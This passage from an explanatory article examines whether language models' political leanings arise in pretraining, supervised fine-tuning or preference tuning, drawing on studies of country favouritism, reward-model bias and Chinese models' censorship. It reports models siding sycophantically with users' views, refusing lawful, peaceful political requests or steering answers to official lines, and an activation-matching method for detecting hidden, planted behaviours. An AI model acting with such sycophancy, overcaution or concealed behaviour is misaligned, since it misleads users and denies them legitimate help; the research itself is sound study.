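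The tuned Qwen's preference was, on average, almost as strong on politically charged disputes, such as those over sovereignty, as on more routine ones. But it varied with the opposing country, with scores above +4 against Japan, the United States and France and around +1 against Venezuela and Indonesia. This looks at least partly like a preference against Western-aligned countries. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the score from +3.09 to +1.37.

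The preference also extended to disputes involving invented countries. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral rated "Bretherland" highest. Neither model can have memorised verdicts about these countries, so post-training must have affected how the models respond to a whole class of names. The models presumably learned to associate names like "Zhaodong" with China during pretraining.

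The prompts for the tuned models included an extra sentence acknowledging valid perspectives on both sides. This made the models less likely to refuse, but it could have distorted the comparison because the base models' prompts lacked it. Bladon and Bent repeated the test with matching prompts for Qwen and Mistral, and the measured shifts changed by only about 0.3.

### How strong is the link to the developer's country?

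Six of the seven families moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country. If each direction were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would occur 16 times in 128 (p = 0.125), which is too weak to rule out chance. A second test, which also uses the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032.

The second result relies on two questionable families. GLM's base version started at −1.47, far from the others. It may already have learned from instruction data, so its +1.36 may not measure the full effect of post-training. Leaving GLM out raises p to about 0.07. Mistral's base version almost never gives a permitted answer, and in English its tuned version puts only 9% of its probability on the two answer letters. Leaving out Mistral as well raises p to about 0.17. With so few families left, the result doesn't support a general rule, but it isn't evidence against one either.

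The final scores are less striking than the shifts. Of the four Chinese developers' models, only Qwen finished clearly in favour of China on this test. Baichuan's +0.17 is not significantly different from zero, and GLM and Yi finished below zero.

A Western model that becomes less favourable to China does not necessarily become more favourable to its own country. The tuned Mistral scored −1.46 on favour towards France in English and +0.45 in French. Bladon and Bent present the French result as the only case of a tuned model favouring France, but in their figures for French prompts, Gemma scored higher, at +0.57, and four other models also scored above zero. Mistral stands out for how much its score changed with the language, but even that is uncertain because it gave permitted answers far more often in French than in English.

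The pattern weakens further when models reason in writing before answering. Qwen's final answers then favoured China about as often as its opponents, because Qwen tended to choose option B whichever country that was. Its preference for China remained only in the answer probabilities, with log-odds of +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. GLM's log-odds moved to −2.47, well against China. Only the tuned models were tested this way, so the results can't show how post-training changed reasoned answers.

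The base models were also slightly less neutral than the conclusion suggests. All seven scored below zero, and the six other than GLM ranged from −0.73 to −0.15. A score of −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. English-language pretraining text may therefore have given all seven models a slight lean against China, which post-training then strengthened in the Western models and reversed in Qwen.

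### Is it the humans rather than the data?

Post-training also uses data, although the study's title attributes the preference to humans rather than data. The comparison is between a vast body of text that developers filtered and a much smaller one that they assembled for a purpose. The examples in the smaller body don't have to come from people. If Alibaba used model-written preference data, as the Olmo 3 team did, Qwen's preference could have come from another model.

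Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which part of post-training is responsible, because the developers don't disclose enough to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and safety training. They also can't tell whether any developer intended the result. Training for helpfulness or for fewer refusals could change a model's preferences between countries as a side effect.

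Bladon and Bent's results count against one simple version of inheritance, in which a model trained on a great deal of Chinese text favours China from the start. Qwen's base version put 99.8% of its probability on the two permitted letters, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from −0.34 to +0.04. The test showed no strong preference for China, but Bladon and Bent accept that post-training might have made a hidden preference visible rather than created it.

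The disputes also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the subjects on which a Chinese developer would have most reason to intervene, because they don't fit a story in which any two countries can swap places. A model could score zero on this test and still repeat official positions on all four.

### Do other tests find a preference for the home country?

Buyl and colleagues reached a broader conclusion in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026. They found that models tend to adopt the ideological perspectives of the companies and countries that build them, according to Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026). Most of the shifts in the table are in the direction this finding would predict. But a link between developers and finished models doesn't show which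 stage of training is responsible, because developers also choose the pretraining text. A Chinese company may collect more Chinese web pages than an American one, and therefore more state news.

Other studies suggest that Chinese models are often less critical of China than Western models are, without preferring it to other countries. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener et al., 2025) asked four models in March 2025 to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the three Western models did, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. It also rated Taiwan and Japan highest of the places tested. The French model, Mistral, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

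Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, found a similar pattern with policies. Four models scored two proposals, for shared customs and cyber-incident platforms, from 0 to 100, and only the named backer changed. GPT-5's scores averaged 80.5 when the United States was the backer and 66.6 when China was. DeepSeek's averaged 85.2 and 84.8, showing neither a home preference nor the American models' lower scores for China. When Chupilkin asked for a short justification with the score, DeepSeek's averages fell to 74.8 for the United States and 61.5 for China. As with GLM, giving reasons made a Chinese model less favourable to China. Each combination of policy and backer had only ten runs, but a gap of 13 points is hard to attribute to noise.

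Models show even less sign of favouring their developer's country when they are asked to act rather than judge. In *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models vote on 5,602 United Nations resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Qwen and DeepSeek tended to disagree with China's votes, and Google's Gemini with those of the United States, which ranked 181st of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. The models may have voted for whatever sounded most peaceful or fair, which need not match any large power's voting record.

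*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help gaining power or taking it from others. The models were slightly more willing to help weaken a party from the United States or its allies than one from China or its allies. The American and Chinese models both showed this bias. The differences in refusal rates were at most 1.7 percentage points.

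Models' values seem to follow the developer's country even less. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all 20 answered more like American respondents than like Chinese ones. Prompting the models in Chinese or telling them they were Chinese reduced the difference only slightly. Einwiller and colleagues found that a developer's home country only weakly predicted how authoritarian its models' answers were. A company can therefore shift how its model judges one government without giving the model that government's values.

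Favouring a country can also involve more than choosing its side. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues found that all seven open-weight models they tested treated countries in tension or open conflict less evenly than fictional ones. Part of the unevenness came from models refusing a request, or rejecting its premise, for some countries and not for others, which a forced choice between two lettered answers can't record.

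### How both findings can be true

Waight and colleagues trace favour towards China's government to pretraining text, but their experiment differs from the comparison by Bladon and Bent in almost every part of its design:

| | Waight and colleagues (experiment) | Bladon and Bent |
|---|---|---|
| Stage that changed | Pretraining text | Post-training |
| What stayed the same | Post-training examples | Base model within each family |
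| Main prompt language | Chinese | English |
| Subject | China's leaders, institutions and political system | Invented disputes between two countries |
| Outcome | Which of two models' written answers is kinder to China | Probability of choosing China over another country |

One design shows that a model's answers change when its pretraining text changes, and the other shows that they change when developers add post-training. Both would happen if a model's attitude depended on both stages, but neither design measures how much each stage contributes to a finished model. The results conflict only if "originates in post-training" means that pretraining text has no effect, and the experiment with state news rules that out.

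The subject of the question also matters. State news contains thousands of sentences about the Communist Party's leadership, which a model can reuse when someone asks whether China is a democracy, but no judgment about an imaginary clash between China and Indonesia. A model could therefore describe China's institutions in official language and still blame China for shooting down the aircraft.

The two sets of results are closer when prompt language is considered. All seven base models in Bladon and Bent's study favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. The counting test gives p = 0.016 for seven out of seven, compared with p = 0.125 for the developers' countries. The shifts are small, averaging about 0.17 without Mistral and GLM, and the Chinese versions of the disputes may have contributed, since a language model translated them in the style of China's state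 news agency. Still, if Chinese pretraining text is more favourable to China, one would expect a difference between languages before post-training.

Five of the seven post-trained models were also more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the gap was not significantly larger than in their base versions (p = 0.66). Much of this gap may therefore come from pretraining, while post-training shifts a model's overall position.

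An older comparison shows that post-training can also reduce a preference that depends on language. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) asked models which country a disputed territory belongs to. The base model BLOOM tended to side with the claimant whose language the question was in. The study's measure of bias was 94.2 for BLOOM and 37.1 for BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of the same size.

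Measuring the effects of pretraining and post-training in one experiment would take at least four models. Researchers could take two copies of a base model, train one further on state news, and then make two versions of each copy with different post-training, such as Alibaba's and Meta's. Asking all four models about institutions and about disputes, in Chinese and in English, could show how far each stage moves the answers and whether either kind of post-training cancels the effect of the news.

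## Which does more, supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning?

Most experiments that test a model after each stage of post-training find larger changes during SFT than during preference tuning. The mathematics of preference tuning also gives a reason to doubt the common belief that models' political attitudes come from RLHF. Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which stage had created the preferences they measured.

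### Why preference tuning starts from the model it is given

RLHF rewards good answers but penalises drift from a frozen reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this objective.

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

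Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ q(y) · ln(q(y) / p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Developers choose β, and a larger β makes drifting more costly. The solution takes three steps:

1. Because r(y) equals β · ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the whole expression can be rewritten as β · Σ q(y) · ln(p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)).
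2. The terms p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't usually add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. The expression now equals β · ln Z minus β times the divergence of q from q*. Training can't change Z, and the divergence is smallest when q = q*.

The ideal result of preference tuning is therefore

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. In log-odds, the reward simply adds to whatever preference the model already had:

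new log-odds of A over B = old log-odds + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

### The postponed election, with numbers

Suppose someone asks whether a government may postpone elections in an emergency. The reference model supports postponement with probability 0.30, stays neutral with probability 0.40 and opposes it with probability 0.30. If all three stances receive the same reward, each probability is multiplied by the same factor. Dividing by Z cancels that factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

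Now suppose that the reward for opposing is 1 higher than the reward for either of the other two stances, and β is 0.5. The factor for opposing is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39.

| Stance | Reference probability | Factor | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Oppose | 0.30 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |

The same reward raises the probability of opposing postponement much less if that probability starts very low. If SFT had left it at 0.02, preference tuning would raise it to only about 0.13. But preference tuning can overcome a low starting point if β is small enough. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the same model would oppose postponement more than 99% of the time.

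### How DPO reaches the same target

RLHF's reward model learns r(y) from compared pairs of answers, usually on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(1) − r(2))))

A reward advantage of 1 therefore means that an answer wins about 73% of comparisons.

DPO turns the earlier solution around. If the trained model satisfies the formula for q(y), its probabilities reveal the reward:

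r(y) = β · ln(q(y) / p(y)) + β · ln Z

Z is hard to calculate because it sums over every possible answer. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. In the election example, β · ln(q/p) is about 0.46 for opposing and −0.54 for supporting, and the difference is the original advantage of 1. DPO can therefore replace the rewards with the language model's own probabilities and train it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

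In theory, then, RLHF and DPO depend equally on the model that SFT produces. They can change its political stances only if the preference comparisons favor one stance over another.

### What Value Drifts measured

Bhatia and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning by running both on four base models, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 at 4 and 8 billion. Their 550 test questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

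The supervised fine-tuning runs used either the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat or Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that an OpenAI model generated. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of the rise came within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but it raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

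The models picked up the stances in their training examples. Among the WildChat conversations that resembled the test questions, 72% were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. In Alpaca, 67% of the matching examples supported the topic. The same base model therefore acquired two different political profiles from datasets meant to teach it to follow instructions. The "installed" explanation predicts this, at least for how often a model takes sides.

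The team then applied preference tuning with two widely used datasets: UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated the answers, and HH-RLHF, which records people's judgments of which answer was more helpful or less harmful. They tried three algorithms: PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. They concluded that preference tuning caused little or no drift.

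Their explanation fits the formula. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers to the election question are neutral, training the model to prefer the better-written one doesn't teach it whether to support postponing elections.

### How small is "minimal"?

The paper's own results are less tidy than that conclusion. With UltraFeedback, the probabilities of supporting and neutral answers changed as follows:

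| Topic | PPO (support / neutral) | DPO (support / neutral) | SimPO (support / neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

Three of these changes are 0.20 or larger, and SimPO raised support for climate action by more than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine combinations, which would be unlikely if the changes were only noise. With PPO and SimPO, supportive answers replaced almost all of the lost neutral answers. With DPO, opposing answers replaced most of them on climate action and immigration, while support and opposition rose equally on abortion.

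Preference tuning's effect is smaller than SFT's largest effects, but "minimal" understates it. A drop of 0.1 to 0.2 in neutral answers is enough to make a model look noticeably more opinionated on a questionnaire.

### What happens when the pairs disagree

To test whether the data or the algorithms limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in stance. They had a large Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. In one version, the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other, the opposing answer was.

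DPO then changed some of the models' stances greatly. On abortion, the opposing share of Llama 3 3B's answers rose by 90 percentage points when the preferred answers in the data opposed it, and the supporting share rose by 84 points when they supported it. The researchers write that DPO only partly shifts a model towards a stance that SFT made unlikely. That describes some of their results, such as the 8-point rise in Qwen 3 4B's opposition to climate action, but not the 90-point rise on abortion, where opposing answers must have gone from at most 10% to at least 90%.

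The formula helps explain how DPO can overturn a starting point so completely. When one side wins every comparison, no finite reward advantage fits the data perfectly, because even an advantage of 10 implies an occasional loss. DPO therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart until training stops, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has less and less effect.

PPO barely changed the stances of models that had gone through SFT on WildChat. No stance changed by more than 0.14 in the detailed results for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model. But DPO has the same objective and the same kind of penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain why the two differ. The training settings may matter more. DPO's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model, was 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's.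 But the learning rate isn't a complete explanation, since SimPO moved stances more than DPO did on UltraFeedback.

Two other details call for caution. For models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, PPO no longer appears to make only small changes, as opposition to progressive economic policy rises by 0.54. However, the paper prints identical stance changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B in this setting, so at least one set must be a mistake. The paper also states that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to its reference model, and reports test runs that agree, but the DPO formula implies the reverse. Either the description is backwards or those runs stopped well short of the theoretical target.

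### Does any of this concern state power?

One of the 11 topics, "elections and politics", directly concerns state authority. Its synthetic answers either supported democracy, fair elections and accountable government, or opposed democracy and supported authoritarian rule. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in models that had gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Model | Preferred answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
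|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | For democracy | −0.03 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 3B | For authoritarian rule | +0.05 | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B | For democracy | +0.02 | +0.52 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3 4B | For authoritarian rule | +0.02 | +0.16 | −0.01 |

DPO on openly authoritarian answers therefore seems able to shift a model's stance on government, more easily in Llama than in Qwen. But the labels are a weak measure of authoritarianism. GPT-4o classified each answer by whether it supported or opposed "elections and politics", without the fuller definition used to create the synthetic data, so a complaint about campaign finance could count as opposition. Llama's supporting answers also rose by 0.08, even though DPO trained it towards opposing ones, so it evidently learned in part to give fewer neutral answers.

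The death penalty, another of the topics, also concerns what a state may do to its citizens. DPO raised Llama's opposition to it by 0.81 when the preferred answers in the data opposed it, but raised support by only 0.30 when they supported it.

These results show that preference tuning can change attitudes to state power when someone designs the data to do it. They don't measure how ordinary preference data affect the elections topic. The closest evidence is the AuAu comparison of Olmo 3's training stages, where the largest changes came with SFT.

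### Other behaviours that people blame on RLHF

Researchers have recently asked the same question about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) note that earlier work usually blamed preference tuning without testing the earlier stages. They tested three models after each stage of training. In one benchmark, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language technology. The table shows the percentage of answers that sided with the user.

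| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Across this and two other benchmarks, the SFT versions already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned versions. That figure understates the importance of preference tuning for some models, because the base models already scored above 70% on this test. Tülu 3 had gained 19.9 points by the end of preference tuning, and 7.2 of them, more than a third, came from preference tuning itself. Olmo 3's biggest jump came after preference tuning, during RLVR, which shows that rewarding checkable answers can have side effects on how a model handles opinions.

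A model's tendency to agree with users can override its usual attitude to authority. For example, a model that rejects authoritarian statements in a neutral questionnaire may still endorse them after a user praises strong leaders.

Evidence from a commercial developer supports the same conclusion. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. None of the tests concerned politics, and the team limits its claim to Gemini.

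*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) also provides a clear counterexample. It tests whether models favour harmless options even when writing the user's side of a conversation, much like the coin-toss test by Marks and colleagues. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference was flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same stages, but its preference stayed near the base level throughout.

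The pairs for Instruct compare ways of answering in a chat, unlike the strong-versus-weak pairs used for Think. So whether the winning and losing answers differed in the relevant respect matters much more than whether a developer used DPO. Bhatia and colleagues found the same with synthetic data.

### Where reward models get their leanings

In RLHF, a political lean can enter through the reward model even if the preference data contains no comparisons of political answers. A reward model is usually built from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a score, so it starts with whatever the language model learned in pretraining.

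The 2024 study *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* found a left lean in existing reward models. It also trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. It used Pythia models of three sizes and four datasets of facts, and removed the few political examples it found in the data. The new models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

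The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. On the death penalty, the reward models trained on facts also scored the right-leaning side higher. The study looked for differences in style that might link truth with left-wing statements and found them mainly in one dataset, so it did not identify the cause. Pretraining is a plausible cause, since Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia's pretraining data lean left.

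*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had ten reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma, score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma to versions of "Love".

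Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in their probabilities, before any preference tuning. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen.

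Llama-based reward models also ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based ones did, even when the question was about the worst thing ever. They may favour such words in any answer, so the higher ranking doesn't show a more favourable attitude to authority.

Because of this inheritance, pretraining influences both of the formula's inputs, the reference model's probabilities and the rewards. The penalty for drifting from the reference model preserves that model's lean, and a reward model built on a similar base may add to it.

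It's less clear that reward models have a consistent left-wing lean. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven of them with answers to US opinion polls and found that they most closely matched less educated people in the American South. They matched groups with more extreme ideologies on either side less well. This seems to contradict the 2024 study, even though both tested UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

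The results probably differ because the studies used different measures. The 2024 study compared the scores of two opposing statements to see which was higher. Elle converted each reward model's scores into a spread of answers and compared it with the spread among real people. That conversion matches the formula with β set to 1 and a reference model that finds all answers equally likely. Mild preferences then produce mixed answers, which resemble those of a divided group of people whichever way the preferences lean. With the smaller β that developers typically use (Bhatia and colleagues set it to 0.1 for DPO), the same small differences in reward would push a model much further to one side.

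### What this means for blaming RLHF

In studies that measured the two stages separately, supervised fine-tuning made the larger change to models' political attitudes more often than preference tuning did. Preference tuning on standard data tended to preserve a model's stances, though it made the models in Value Drifts less neutral and sometimes shifted a fifth or more of their answers. The usual claim that RLHF gives models their political attitudes rests largely on comparisons between base and finished models, which can't separate the effects of the two stages.

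That pattern holds only for preference data in which the two answers mostly agree. Commercial developers don't publish their preference data. If their raters regularly choose between answers that take different sides, or follow written guidelines on which political answers to prefer, RLHF could have a far larger effect on commercial models than it had in these experiments.

RLHF may also have shaped the SFT data. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and Alpaca's came from text-davinci-003, the tuned model that expressed strong approval of Joe Biden. A model that imitates ChatGPT's neutrality learns it through SFT, but that neutrality may reflect the preferences of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers.

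## Does refusing politically sensitive requests come from post-training?

Refusal is the attitude most likely to come from post-training, because a model can refuse a request only when it takes the role of the person being asked, and a base model has no settled role. A base model can write a refusal, since web text contains many of them, but nothing makes it refuse consistently, or on one subject rather than another.

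Post-training gives a model a fixed role and examples of requests to refuse in that role. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this training writes "avoidance patterns" into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it isn't a filter that can be removed to reveal a neutral model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be enough to teach a model to refuse. On tests of unnecessary refusals, Google DeepMind's SFT-only Gemini models behaved much like the released ones, and many of the WildChat answers that Bhatia and colleagues used for SFT were refusals.

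Companies can also add a separate filter that blocks some requests regardless of what the trained model would have written. Outsiders often can't tell these blocks from the model's own refusals, so an apparent refusal by a commercial model may not come from training.

### Chinese models and China's 2023 rules

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so differences in general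 ability can't explain most of the gap on the original 145.

All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which may be because Chinese pretraining text encourages refusals. But the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger, so something about the developers also matters. That could include their choice of pretraining text. If a company removed every page about a dissident, its model might know nothing about that person, which might explain why one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

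Ignorance can't explain every refusal, however. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, even though it had the facts.

Chinese developers have a legal reason to restrict answers to politically sensitive requests. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms (Library of Congress, 2023). By November 2025,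 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

These rules apply to more than one stage of training. Companies must ensure that their training data are lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. In 2025 the regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Baichuan's change could affect pretraining, while 360's may have involved only a filter. So even if the rules caused the refusals, post-training may not have been involved.

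Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules were the cause. Their version of ChatGLM predates the rules and refused least among the Chinese models, which fits a regulatory explanation. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference.

### The same request in China, abroad and in a fictional place

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* provides stronger evidence about what triggers refusals because it changes one feature of a request at a time. It tests ten tuned models: four American, four Chinese and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The 216 political requests cover 18 topics, such as pensions, voter identification and online speech. In each request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something peaceful and lawful.

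The requests differ in three ways. The setting is China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The user wants to organise other people, for instance in a petition drive, or to research and write alone. The user either supports or opposes the government's policy. The table shows how often the models refused in English, by setting.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
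| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Only the city names and the word for the government changed between settings, so the Chinese models were responding to China itself. The results for fictional places show that they weren't reacting to place names in general. Kimi K2.6, for example, drew up a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

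The other two features also mattered. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates across all three settings:

| User's position | Working alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help organising others raised the refusal rate by 27 points on average, while asking for help opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused to help organise support for a government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Organising alone doesn't seem to trigger refusals, since it raised the rate by only 8 points for non-political activities such as a charity book drive, but that comparison used just 12 requests.

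The 53.7% figure includes refusals of requests set outside China. Even if the Chinese models refused every request to organise support for China's government, they must also have refused about 31% of the equivalent requests set elsewhere. A campaign for a pension plan in Paris and Toulouse doesn't threaten China's government, so part of the pattern looks like a broader tendency to refuse help with political organising. The American models show a weaker version of this tendency, refusing 15% of requests to organise others and 0.5% of requests to work alone.

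The Chinese models also refused requests for solo criticism, which a concern with collective action wouldn't require, since solo criticism can't bring a crowd together. They weren't mistaking it for collective action, as three of the four recognised solo criticism 95% of the time when asked to classify requests instead of fulfilling them.

None of this can show which stage of training produced the pattern, because all ten models were finished products and the study counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals. The study lists three possible causes that it can't separate: developers restricting more than the law requires as a precaution, safety training on other subjects also affecting political requests, and the content of the training data.

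### Comparing Qwen before and after post-training

More direct evidence on the stage comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Post-training changes activations on almost every prompt, so the team first had to remove its general effects:

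1. They trained a copy of the base model to reproduce the tuned model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat.
2. They gave the copy and the tuned model 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject, and measured how far their activations still differed at the end of each prompt.
3. They expressed each group's average difference in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

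Of the 518 groups, the one on politically sensitive Chinese topics showed the largest divergence between the copy and the tuned model, at 3.6 to 5.0 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the set of prompts. If post-training had affected sensitive and everyday topics in the same way, the copy should have matched the tuned model on both. When the team repeated the procedure with Llama 2, the same group fell below the average for ordinary prompts, so turning a base model into an assistant does not always produce this divergence.

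This is modest evidence that Qwen's post-training changed how the model handles these topics. Qwen scored 5.0, while models in which researchers had planted a hidden behaviour scored between 7 and 205 on the same measure. An older DeepSeek model scored lower still, at 0.9 to 1.8.

The activations also don't show what the tuned Qwen would have written, so the difference could come from refusals, official phrasing or the favour towards China that Bladon and Bent measured in the same model.

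Haselhorst and colleagues stop short of concluding that Alibaba installed the behaviour deliberately. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't distinguish a planned restriction from any other effect of post-training. In an appendix, they express high confidence that the behaviour was deliberate, but they rule out that conclusion in their list of limitations.

A stronger test would give the matched requests about China, other countries and fictional places to one Chinese model after each stage of training. The public versions of Olmo 3 would be less informative, because an American non-profit has little reason to train a model to refuse questions about China.

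### Fewer refusals can mean more official framing

Refusal counts can also miss other forms of control. Frank asked successive Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. A Google model rated the answers that weren't refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (purely the official line).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Official framing |
|---|---|---|---|
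| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 each | 5.00 |

The models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings. Counting only refusals would make the 2026 models look the least restricted, although their answers followed the official line most closely.

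Each model was asked only 16 questions, so the rise and fall in refusals could be partly due to chance. Refusing and steering are also hard to separate, since the judge thought two of the 9B model's answers resembled refusals. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found something similar with many more requests. The Chinese models avoided the task without openly refusing, for instance by directing the user to official channels, in 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English.

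Refusals and official framing could come from different stages of training. Waight and colleagues showed that a model can learn official language from state news in its pretraining data. If a developer then trained the model to refuse less, that language might become more visible. But Frank did not test base versions of these Qwen models, so they could equally have learned the framing in post-training.

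### Refusing to help people evade bad rules

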